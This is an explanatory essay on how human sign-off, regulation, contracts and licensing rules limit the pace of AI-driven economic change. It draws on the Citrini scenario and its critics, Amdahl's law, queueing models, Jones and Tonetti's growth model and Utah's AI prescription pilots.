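# How human sign-off, regulation, union agreements and local rules limit the speed of AI-driven economic change

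## The claim that AI can change the economy only as fast as people allow

An approval requirement is a rule or agreement that prevents a process from going ahead or changing until a named person or body agrees. Some approval requirements apply to every case, like a doctor's signature on a prescription. Others apply once, as when a city licenses a taxi company, which can then run its cars without asking again. Most of these requirements are older than artificial intelligence (AI), but software can now do much of the work they govern. People who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years tend to assume that this work will change as fast as the software does. Their critics answer that much of it can change only as fast as doctors, regulators, unions and city councils agree to the change.

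The argument reached a wide public in February 2026, after an investment newsletter published a piece of financial fiction.

### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which most readers know by its headline, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", takes the form of a memo from 30 June 2028. Citrini published it on 22 February 2026 with a co-author, Alap Shah, and labelled it a scenario, not a prediction. As the memo opens, US unemployment stands at 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, is 38 per cent below its peak of October 2026. The rest is an account of how things got there:

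- Late 2025: AI coding tools improve sharply. (This part was already history when Citrini published.)
- 2026: Companies lay off white-collar staff, and profits and share prices rise. The software company ServiceNow cuts 15 per cent of its workforce, partly because its customers, having cut their own staff, need fewer licences.
- Early 2027: Ordinary people use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of several steps by themselves, without thinking about it. The agents shop around for insurance, book travel, squeeze estate agents' commissions, and move payments off the card networks and on to stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar.
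- Mid-2027: The US is in recession. New claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000, the most since April 2020.
- Autumn 2027: Software companies default on their loans, among them Zendesk, with $5 billion of debt. Markets crash in November.
- June 2028: House prices in San Francisco are 11 per cent down on the year. Labour's share of national income, 56 per cent in 2024, is 46 per cent.

All of this comes from a loop that Citrini said has "no natural brake". AI improves, companies need fewer people, the people they dismiss spend less, and companies with weaker sales buy more AI to protect their margins. Citrini argued that a slump gives companies more reason to buy AI because replacing staff with it lowers their total spending. In its example, a company that spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has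 quadrupled, but the total has dropped from $105 million to $90 million.

In Citrini's memo, no one refuses an AI system permission to do something. Agents take over tax preparation and routine legal work without objection from licensing boards, and no bank or supervisor stops them from sending money through new channels. Slow human agreement mainly keeps the government from helping in time. State insurance regulators tighten their rules after the loans have gone bad, and in June 2028 politicians are still arguing about payments to displaced workers.

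The post that launched the essay drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). On Monday 23 February, the next trading day, American Express fell 7.2 per cent, Mastercard 5.8 per cent and Visa 4.5 per cent, according to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026). The essay contributed to a wider sell-off, which PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk* put at an estimated $300 billion.

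It is hard to say how much of that Citrini caused. President Trump had threatened to raise tariffs, tension with Iran was growing, and IBM lost 13.1 per cent after the AI company Anthropic unveiled new coding tools. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, likened the episode to the radio play of *The War of the Worlds* that some listeners mistook for news, but he said only that the essay may have played a role. The fall in card shares had faded by 7 March, according to Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026). By then, though, companies were discussing the idea on earnings calls and racing to build agent payment systems that hardly anyone yet used.

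### Replies about speed

Many economists criticized the essay's macroeconomics. The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) reported that Tyler Cowen thought the essay "incorrect right off the bat" and Noah Smith called it a "scary bedtime story". Other critics objected to its timeline.

Citadel Securities, a trading firm, published Frank Flight's reply, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, on 24 February 2026. Flight accused commentators of assuming that because AI can speed up its own improvement, the economy will adopt it at the same accelerating pace. He wrote that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption". Past technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly while they were expensive, fast as costs fell, and slowly again once the remaining users had less to gain. As evidence that AI use was not rising rapidly along such a curve,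 Flight cited a survey of working-age Americans in which the share using generative AI every day at work was roughly stable. Job advertisements for software engineers, who were expected to be the first to lose their jobs, were up 11 per cent on the year.

Flight's most developed argument was that the price of computing power could slow AI-driven economic change. To replace office workers on a large scale, companies would need orders of magnitude more computing power than they use now. Their demand would push up its price until a task cost more to run on a computer than to give to a person, and companies would then keep the person.

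This limit is not very firm, because the point at which a machine becomes more expensive than a worker moves whenever someone builds a more efficient chip or model. The survey evidence has a different weakness. Citrini dated the worst of its crisis to 2027 and 2028, so flat survey results in early 2026 do not refute it.

The Citadel Securities note lists regulatory approvals among other limits, such as energy and organisational change, but Flight offered no evidence about approvals in particular. How badly AI hurts workers depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily machines can make up for less labour. Flight expected democracies facing mass displacement to change their regulation and budgets in ways that would hold this elasticity down. If that is right, AI may face new approval requirements as well as existing ones, because frightened voters can ask for them.

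John Loeber built and sold a company that moved insurance brokerages from personal service to software. In *Contra Citrini7*, Loeber draws on that experience to argue that everything takes much longer than people expect, even people who already know this. The main example is the American estate agent. People have predicted the end of that job for twenty years, but agents are still there and still well paid. Loeber attributes this to "market inertia and regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is an industry's hold over the rules that govern it.

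AI would affect those two causes quite differently. Buyers who use an agent out of habit may stop as soon as a good, cheap alternative comes along, but buyers whose transaction requires an agent, as Loeber's own house purchase did, have to use one however good the alternative is. Loeber did not estimate how much of the agents' survival each cause explains. Loeber thought the delay was temporary and expected to become obsolete one day too, but only after governments had had time to prepare.

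Other replies dealt less with speed. Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* covers a poll of finance experts on whether an AI productivity boom in services would substantially reduce the share prices of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61 per cent were uncertain, 29 per cent disagreed and 10 per cent agreed. Only a comment by Anil Kashyap addressed speed. He thought Citrini depicted large organisations as responding "way, way more quickly than is plausible". PYMNTS came closest to naming approval requirements when it observed that Visa and Mastercard run regulated settlement systems tied to fraud management and legal compliance.

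On Thursday of the same week, however, a large organisation did change quickly. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, announced that it would cut its staff by 40 per cent, and told shareholders that "intelligence tools" had changed what it means to build and run a company. The shares rose nearly 14 per cent the next day (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The week the AI scare turned real*). Dorsey's explanation may be incomplete. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) interprets weak job growth as a sign that American companies in general believe they hired too many people. Still, Block's decision weakens the argument that inertia alone will slow change. American employers can generally make such a cut without first asking a regulator, and Block did it in a single announcement.

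Estimates of how quickly AI would change the economy varied widely. Citrini's scenario covered a little over two years. Goldman Sachs, which Lichtenberg also quoted, assumed a ten-year adoption cycle in its forecasts but conceded that the effects might come sooner. The longest estimate came from two computer scientists who, before Citrini published its scenario, had argued that change would be slow.

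### AI as normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will reach the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because it has to pass through four stages that run at different speeds. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word does not mean unimportant.

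*Invention* is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. *Innovation* turns methods into products that people and businesses can use. *Adoption* is the decision of a person or firm to use a technology. *Diffusion* is the spread of the technology through an economy, including the changes in organisations and laws that this requires. Invention raises capability, which is what an AI system can do in a test, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Capability can jump overnight without changing the economy, because innovation, adoption and diffusion have not happened yet.

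The later stages also feed back on each other, and this loop takes up much of the time. Developers watch people use a product, fix the problems they find, and then release it more widely. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, could go through this kind of cycle in hours because losing a game against itself did no harm. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades because each round of driving on real roads had to be small enough to be safe, and the data from that round helped make the next one possible.

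Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from this that AI spreads most slowly where mistakes do most harm. Their main evidence is a list, from their earlier work, of about 50 ways institutions make decisions about individuals using statistical predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or whether a child is at risk of abuse. They found that most of these rely on decades-old techniques, chiefly regression on a small number of hand-picked factors. More complex machine learning was rare, and transformers, the design behind language models, were "nowhere to be found".

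They gave safety as a major reason. Their example was a tool from the hospital software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. That information was in the patient records used for testing, but it was not yet available when a prediction would have been useful.

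The sepsis case is a good argument for testing medical software before hospitals rely on it. But it is, if anything, evidence against the claim that high-stakes uses of AI spread slowly, because hospitals adopted the tool for a life-threatening condition while it was still faulty.

Narayanan and Kapoor relied on an August 2024 survey for evidence about everyday work. In it, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Changing how one works takes longer than opening a new product, which anyone can do on the day of its release.

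Much of this evidence is out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, and unreliability as a major barrier to useful agents. Coding agents have since improved enough that neither judgement holds. Citrini's starting point, that a competent developer could copy the core of a business software product in weeks, already described what existing tools could do. The list of 50 uses is dated because it covers systems that score people, whereas language models mostly entered working life through staff who use them to draft, summarise and write programs. The fact that no court scores defendants with a transformer is therefore poor evidence of how many court clerks use one.

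These changes came mostly in work that didn't need a regulator's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor expected bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices, to keep limiting how fast AI is adopted for high-stakes uses. The evidence from coding agents doesn't show whether that expectation is correct.

### Permission and the other brakes

Flight, Loeber, and Narayanan and Kapoor all name rules alongside other limits on how fast AI can change the economy. Flight also lists capital, energy and organisational change, and Loeber lists inertia. Narayanan and Kapoor add work habits, know-how that nobody in an organisation has written down, and data that its owners will not or are not allowed to share.

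Grouping all the causes of delay together does no harm in a general description of slow change, but a forecast needs to separate them because they end under different conditions. Computing power gets cheaper. Staff learn, and firms whose staff don't learn lose business to those whose staff do. An approval requirement stays in force however good the software becomes, until the required person or body agrees or somebody changes the rule. One test for an approval requirement is whether a firm would still need someone's consent to use an AI system that was free, faultless and familiar to everyone in the firm.

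In insurance claims, it can be hard to tell whether people remain involved because AI can't do the work or because rules require them. Amrish Singh, who runs Liberate, a start-up that automates work for insurers, told Lichtenberg that the company was handling about 2.8 million automated actions a month, on tasks such as answering calls and emails. Singh thought every claim would still need a visit from a human adjuster, because people are so good at judging unusual circumstances. That is an opinion about capability. Insurers can drop the visit if models come to judge circumstances as well as adjusters do, unless a regulation requires the adjuster's signature. With or without such a rule, an observer today would see software answering the messages and a person settling the claim.

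With the other brakes set aside, the claim that AI moves only as fast as people allow comes apart into two halves:

1. A digital process with no approval requirement changes at machine speed, that is, as fast as someone can rewrite the software and switch it on.
2. A process with an approval requirement changes at the speed of whoever must agree.

The first half of the claim is more open to challenge, and some of the best evidence that economic change is slow counts against it. American factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show much gain from electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay to redesigning buildings, reorganising work and training people differently, and do not mention waiting for permission. Factories are physical, so the comparison does not settle the question for software. But if offices that need nobody's consent also change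 slowly, the main thing holding them back is something other than consent.

The second half of the claim fails if processes that require approval change as quickly as those that don't, which is quite possible. Once a company has a one-time permission, it may move as fast as any other. Where each case needs its own sign-off, as with prescriptions or payments, people can come to approve quickly without reading what is on the screen. A slow sign-off matters far more if everything else in the process has to wait for it.

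Simply comparing hospitals with software companies would not settle either half of the claim, because regulators tend to require approval where errors do the most harm, and a prudent firm would move slowly there anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the speed limits in high-stakes work as safety-related and often enforced through regulation, which leaves open how fast hospitals would move without the regulation. Comparing the same task under different rules, in two neighbouring states or in one state before and after the law changed, gives better evidence.

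## Why one slow step can set the pace of a whole process

A file might take 20 working days to process. Staff spend 15 of those days preparing it on their computers, and for the other 5 it waits for somebody's approval. If AI makes the computer work 100 times faster, the 15 days shrink to just over an hour, but the approval still takes 5 days. The applicant gets an answer after 5.15 days instead of 20, so the whole process is only about four times faster.

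### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about parallel computing in 1967. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that they can share out among themselves, and the rest takes as long as before. If a share s of the total time becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

For the file, the digital share of the work (s) is 0.75 and the speedup of that work (k) is 100, so the whole process runs 3.9 times faster. Raising k from 100 to 1,000 cuts the total time to 5.015 days, which saves only about an hour. Even infinitely fast software would leave the 5 days of waiting, so the overall speedup can never exceed 1/(1−s), which here is fourfold.

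Speeding up the approval step also becomes much more valuable. Cutting a day from it used to shorten the whole process by 5 per cent, but once the software is fast, the same cut shortens it by nearly 20 per cent.

The maximum speedup is even lower when AI speeds up a smaller part of the work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, describes a case where engineers spend a fifth of their time generating candidate designs. An AI that does this 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster, and an infinitely fast one would make it 1.25 times faster.

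The same paper warns that, contrary to the formula's assumption, real work does not run one step at a time. Suppose the approver could read the file while staff were still preparing it. The process would then take 15 days without AI and 5 with it, a threefold gain. Or suppose the approval comes from a committee that meets once a month. Finishing the file two weeks early may then bring no gain, because it would have been ready for the same meeting anyway.

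Amdahl's ceiling on speedup is a best case. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports an experiment that timed teams of AI models working on shared tasks. Their speedups fell well short of the ceiling, even on the tasks that were easiest to divide.

In 1988, John Gustafson made a well-known reply to Amdahl, which Liang (2026) applies to AI in *The Novelty Bottleneck*. Gustafson pointed out that people who get a faster computer tend to give it bigger problems, so the fixed workload in Amdahl's formula is unrealistic. An office with AI could likewise take on more files instead of finishing the same ones sooner. This is a good answer if the slow step can handle the extra files, but if a person has to approve each one, the extra files will wait in a queue.

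### What happens when the files queue

Suppose one reviewer clears 40 files a day on average, which in an eight-hour day means 12 minutes each. In the simplest queue model, files arrive at random and some take longer to review than others. The average time from a file's arrival to the decision, in days, is

$$\frac{1}{40-\text{arrivals per day}}$$

At 20 arrivals a day, a file spends 24 minutes with the reviewer, half of it waiting. At 36 arrivals it spends a quarter of a day, and at 39 a full day. The reviewer works at the same speed in all three cases, but files arrive in bursts, and a reviewer who is almost always busy has little time to catch up after a burst.

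If a reviewer can approve 40 files a day and 40 or more arrive, the average wait never becomes stable. With 60 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by 20 files a day. After four working weeks it reaches 400 files, and a new file waits ten working days. Even if AI let staff prepare 600 files a day, the reviewer would still approve only 40.

An office can ease a bottleneck at human review by hiring reviewers, sending them fewer files or making each review quicker. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) shows how the first two work together, using software that decides clear cases itself and refers doubtful ones to a team of experts. The queue stays stable as long as the software refers fewer cases each day than the team can clear. If 60 cases arrive each day and a single reviewer can clear 40, the software must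 refer fewer than two thirds of them. When the experts can't keep up, the system refers fewer cases and allows more mistakes.

If a law requires a signature on every file, an office cannot speed up the process by sending fewer files to reviewers. It can only add reviewers or make each review quicker.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team in which an AI drafts work at almost no cost and a person checks it. Some errors get past the check and come back to the same team as repairs. In this model, AI can relieve an overloaded team only if checking plus expected repairs takes less human time than doing the job by hand. How fast the AI writes its drafts doesn't affect this condition.

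Meeting that condition does not guarantee shorter waits. In one of the paper's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, checking a draft takes half an hour, but 15 per cent of drafts need long repairs, so the average task takes 51 minutes. Yet when tasks arrive at half the rate the team could handle by hand, the average wait before anyone starts on a task rises from 33 minutes without AI to 42 minutes with it, because a few very long jobs hold up everything behind them. AI shortens the wait only when tasks arrive at more than about 76 per cent of that rate.

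Bartolucci and Vivo's model also predicts that reviewers will check less when they are busy, since every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In one simulation, the reviewer passed drafts unread if the apparent chance of an error was below 11 per cent. When risky drafts were made more common, that threshold rose to 33 per cent. The simulation assumes a rational reviewer and does not measure how real ones behave. But it shows how the limit of 40 files a day could rise without any change in the law if the reviewer signs files without reading them.

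### Weak links in a whole economy

An economy has more ways round a slow step than an office does. Companies can move staff to it, and customers can buy something else. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, here meaning how easily one task can make up for another. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a model of economic growth around it. In its simplest form, output is

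$$Y=\left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where Y<sub>i</sub> is the amount of task i that people or machines get done. If σ is below one, every task is essential. Even with an infinite amount of every task but one, output is no larger than the amount of the one that remains. Economists call such a task a weak link. Jones (2026), in the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices at lightning speed for a person who still has to decide which matrix to invert.

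At σ = 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law. Both exponents become −1, so output is 1 divided by the sum of all the 1/Y<sub>i</sub>. In the 20-day file example, the digital step processes one fifteenth of a file a day and the approval step one fifth. The formula gives 1/(15 + 5), or one twentieth of a file a day, so each file takes 20 days, the sum of the 15 and 5 days for the two steps.

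For other values of σ, Jones and Tonetti derive how much output grows if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy:

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Jones used this in a talk in May 2026 to ask what would happen if we had infinite software. Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, so at σ = 0.5 the answer is that we would be 2 per cent richer. Jones and Tonetti also tried a much more drastic case, in which AI does half of all the work people are now paid for, equal to a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. The result depends heavily on σ:

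| σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinitely productive AI in half of all paid work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The paper sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that substitution between individual tasks must be harder than that, because those estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks. They also point out that a chip has 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. When σ is below one, something that becomes extremely abundant should receive a smaller share of income.

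Jones seems to have become more pessimistic about substitution since then. A journal published Jones's essay in summer 2026, and its managing editor's blog, Conversable Economist, reports a gain of 19 per cent from replacing half of all economic inputs. The formula gives that figure if σ is 0.2.

Jones and Tonetti's formula can understate how much a cheap but slow approval limits output, because its s is a share of spending, while s in Amdahl's law is a share of time. The file waits 5 days for approval, a quarter of the total time, but the reviewer's 12 minutes might be 1 per cent of the cost. Using the cost share, with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive machines in all the other steps would raise output a hundredfold. Using the time share, the most they could raise it is fourfold.

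### Past automation and the two simulations

Jones and Tonetti asked what would have happened if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. This scenario resembles a very broad approval requirement. By their estimate, at least 87 per cent of the growth in productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) up to 2023 would have disappeared. Most of the benefit of better machines came from letting them take over more tasks, which is what a rule that reserves a task for people prevents.

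The exact figure is not very reliable. It ranges from 57 per cent when σ is 0.1 to 134 per cent when σ is 0.5, and the higher figure would mean that productivity had fallen.

For the future, they simulate an economy in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run it at two speeds:

- **AI as a continuation of historical patterns.** Machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as in American private business since 1950. Annual growth rises from 2 per cent to 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been at constant growth.
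- **AI as a break with the past.** Machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Before 2060 income becomes infinite, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

These figures come from the March 2026 version, and later ones are somewhat higher. Jones's May slides put growth in the fast simulation at 7.3 per cent in 2030 and 13 per cent in 2040. The estimated income gain for 2060 in the slow simulation was 19 per cent in Jones's February slides, 13 per cent in the March version and 15 per cent in the May slides.

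A more serious weakness is the measure of past automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6-point lead of machines over people in private business falls to 0.1 points.

Small errors also matter because the slow simulation is close to a tipping point. By the paper's approximation, growth eventually explodes if firms initially automate more than about 1.75 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. The estimate for private business is 1.7 per cent.

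Both simulations have versions with and without tasks that machines can never take over. At the slow speed, permanently keeping 3 per cent of tasks human makes almost no difference to incomes for 75 years, because machines are still taking over the other tasks. At the fast speed, it determines whether growth explodes before 2060. A task that the law reserves for people may therefore cost the economy very little if AI progresses slowly, but a great deal if it progresses quickly.

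### Four kinds of delay

Jones and Tonetti describe tasks that can't be automated until machines are good enough. Approval requirements can cause delays in four other ways, which have very different effects over time. Suppose AI would let an office handle 400 files a day instead of 40, starting today.

- **Per-case sign-off** caps output for as long as the requirement lasts. If the office's reviewers can sign 40 files a day, it handles 40 a day in the first year and 40 a day in the tenth.
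- **A one-time permission** only postpones the start. If a regulator takes two years to grant it, the office handles 400 a day from the third year on and gets eight of the first ten years' gains.
- **A rule change** takes at least as long as a legislature needs to take up a bill and pass it. No one can say in advance when that will be, and the legislature can vote no.
- **A contract**, such as a union agreement that restricts automation, reopens on a date that both sides know. If it runs for four years and the AI arrives at a random moment in that period, the office waits two years on average and never more than four for new talks. The union may agree earlier in return for something, or insist on the same restriction again.

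Liang's model of AI-assisted work helps explain why per-case sign-off is so different from a one-time permission. Liang assumes that people must specify, check and correct some part of what AI does, so twice the work needs about twice the human effort. Better AI reduces the effort per unit, but the total still grows in proportion to the work. The model leaves out regulatory approval, which Liang groups with clinical trials and product shipping as a delay on top of the human effort. That treatment fits a one-time permission, which takes as long for a company with ten customers as for one with ten million. Per-case sign-off belongs inside the model because the effort grows with every case.

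A delay for approval can recur, and it can also become a limit on how often improvements reach users. A company that needs permission from one city after another faces a new delay each time it expands. A regulator may also want to approve every new version of a product. If each approval takes a year and developers release a version every three months, users are always about four versions behind. They still get a new version every three months, provided the regulator can keep up with the releases. If it can approve only one version a year, the others have to wait in a queue.

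One delay can also prolong another. Per-case sign-off usually continues until somebody changes the rule that requires it, so reviewers may limit output for as long as it takes to pass a law.

### Do the weak links hold?

The most direct criticism of Jones and Tonetti's forecasts comes from the blog Bayesian Investor, whose author expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The blogger doesn't dispute the formula much, but argues that σ will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and that general-purpose robots will bring this about around the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti name looking after a confused patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class as tasks that people will probably do for decades. The blogger expects machines to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

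The criticism of the data is fair, because Jones and Tonetti's series end between 2017 and 2023 and so miss most of what AI has learned to do. But σ would still matter if the scarce input were energy instead of labour, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030. The argument therefore predicts only that people will stop being the bottleneck, and better robots don't imply that for steps that require a person's approval.

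Bayesian Investor's possible answer to this is that the economy can expand even if something prevents automation in a few areas, such as dementia care. That could be true of many licensed services, but it is harder to believe of permission to build power stations, since Bayesian Investor also expects energy to be scarce.

In Jones and Tonetti's version of the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that this leaves out companies' strong incentive to direct research at the bottlenecks. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, reach a related result in a model where machines learn from data. When tasks in their model are poor substitutes (a low σ), investment flows towards those where machines have the least data, and automation keeps spreading. A low σ increases both the harm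 a bottleneck does and the profit from removing it.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti with Davidson and colleagues, who find that growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The two groups disagree less than it seems, since Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation also ends in explosive growth.

Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model, as a stock that grows with investment. These workers would relieve any shortage of labour that software can fill, but not a shortage of people with the legal power to sign.

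Coey's point about joint work is more useful for approvals. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine does each task, but in practice people often work with AI on the same task. Suppose AI helped the reviewer clear 80 files a day instead of 40. The 60 files arriving each day would no longer create an endless backlog, and each would get a decision in a twentieth of a day on average. The reviewer would no longer be the bottleneck, even though the law would still require one.

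### Can a firm design the slow step away?

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks but allow for new ways of doing each one. For example, tilling the soil has remained a task as farmers moved from doing it by hand to using an ox and plough, and now a satellite-guided tractor.

A firm may also be able to drop a step altogether, and approvals are in some ways easier to drop than ploughing. Changing the law doesn't remove the need to plough where a crop requires it, but a bank could make a loan without a particular signature tomorrow if the rule requiring that signature disappeared. While the rule remains, a firm may still be able to rearrange its work so that one signature covers a batch of cases, or offer a product that doesn't need the signature, depending on how the rule is written.

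This makes it doubtful that a legal requirement is a "task" in the model's sense. In the model, a firm hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine does it more cheaply than a worker, so each improvement in the machine brings that moment closer. If the law requires a person's signature, however, no improvement lets the firm hand over the task until the rule changes, and then the whole task may pass to the machine at once. One could represent this by setting the machine's productivity at zero until the rule changes and then letting it jump, but the model would not explain when the change happens.

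In Jones and Tonetti's model, when machines take over some tasks, firms move workers to the remaining ones, which eases the shortage there. A firm can do this with licensed staff if it can find them, but it can't send its spare employees to work at the regulator to speed up approvals. The need for official approval could therefore be a tighter constraint than the model implies while it lasts, and then disappear more suddenly.

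The person who signs off on work both checks it and takes responsibility if it turns out to be wrong. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat both as part of verification, which they expect to become the main limit on growth as AI makes other work cheap. Better tools may speed up the checking. They also foresee companies that insure the results of AI systems, so a firm might not need an individual professional to take responsibility for each decision.

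Catalini and colleagues argue that verification takes human time, which makes it scarce even where no law requires it. Without a law, though, firms can do less of it. The researchers expect competition to push firms to release work that nobody has properly checked, because firms keep the profits while others bear much of the risk. If the researchers are right, human checking will slow AI down mainly where a law, an insurer or a customer insists on it.

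## What happens to speed and quality when a person must check the AI

Where a law requires a human check, each case goes through five steps. The AI produces a draft, and a person reads it, corrects it if necessary, approves it and takes responsibility for it. Better software speeds up the first step, which may already take only seconds. Reading takes as long as the person needs to understand the draft and look up whatever it leaves out. The person makes corrections only when something is wrong, so the average time spent on them depends on the AI's error rate. Approving takes one click. Taking responsibility takes no extra time, but it affects how long the person reads, because they could lose their licence or be sued over a mistake.

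If drafting gets faster but checking does not, drafts pile up waiting to be checked, like the files that waited for a single reviewer in the earlier example. Even without a queue, a draft that arrives at eleven at night waits until somebody starts work in the morning.

Utah is a good place to study this, because the state is letting companies remove a doctor's check in stages.

### Two prescribing pilots

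The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. The start-up Doctronic has used the sandbox to renew prescriptions since January 2026. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that patients confirm they are in Utah and upload a selfie and photo ID. A chatbot asks about symptoms, other drugs and changes in their medical history. The software then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. A renewal costs $4, and about 190 medicines are eligible, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

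The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title, sets out three stages of physician review for prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, physicians check renewals before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after the pharmacy receives it. They then check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

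On 5 October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began using AI to issue first prescriptions, for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a narrow system, which can choose only from approved courses of topical treatment and does not take severe cases. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them, up to the 500th patient. After that they check a weekly sample. (ASCO AI in Oncology gives the second stage 500 patients of its own, which would extend it to the 600th.)

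To estimate the effect on physicians' time, suppose each patient gets one prescription, a physician takes four minutes to read a case at any stage, and the final sample is one case in ten.

| Stage | Nolla | Doctronic | Physician time per patient | Does the patient wait for a physician? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before issue | Patients 1–100 | Patients 1–250 | 4 minutes | Yes |
| Review of every case afterwards | Patients 101–500 | Patients 251–1,250 | 4 minutes | No |
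| Sample | Everyone after that | Everyone after that | 24 seconds | No |

Moving from the first stage to the second spares the patient the wait but saves no physician time. The third stage cuts physician time per patient by 90 per cent.

Even when physicians review only one case in ten, their work grows with the number of patients. If they instead review a fixed 20 cases a week, they spend 80 minutes whether the AI treats 200 patients that week or 20,000. Per-case sign-off then becomes close to a one-time permission with a little regular review.

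Removing the physician's approval may save patients little time. Medical Economics (2026) cites an average wait of about 26 days for a new patient's appointment. If a Nolla patient would otherwise have waited that long, and a physician approves the AI's prescription within a day, the first stage already saves about 25 days. Removing the approval can save at most one more day. Doctronic's patients have less to gain in the first stage because a renewal often needs no appointment.

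### Doctronic's results

Nolla's pilot is too new to have produced results of its own. The company says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations in earlier real-world cases. Doctronic has results from its first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both describe. Out of every 100 cases:

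- The AI recommended renewal in 72. The first physician agreed in about 66 of these and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 6.
- The AI passed 28 to a physician, who thought this was right in about 19 and overcautious in about 9.

Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals at first reading. The share rises to 97 per cent if one counts every case in which either the first physician or a second one agreed. But the second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had not agreed, so the higher figure corrects for first reviewers who were too strict and not for those who were too lenient.

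The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, noted that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other and that an outside evaluation had begun. That is encouraging, but doctors who agree can all be wrong, and nobody has yet reported how the patients' health compared with that of patients who renewed in the ordinary way. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits after about three months.

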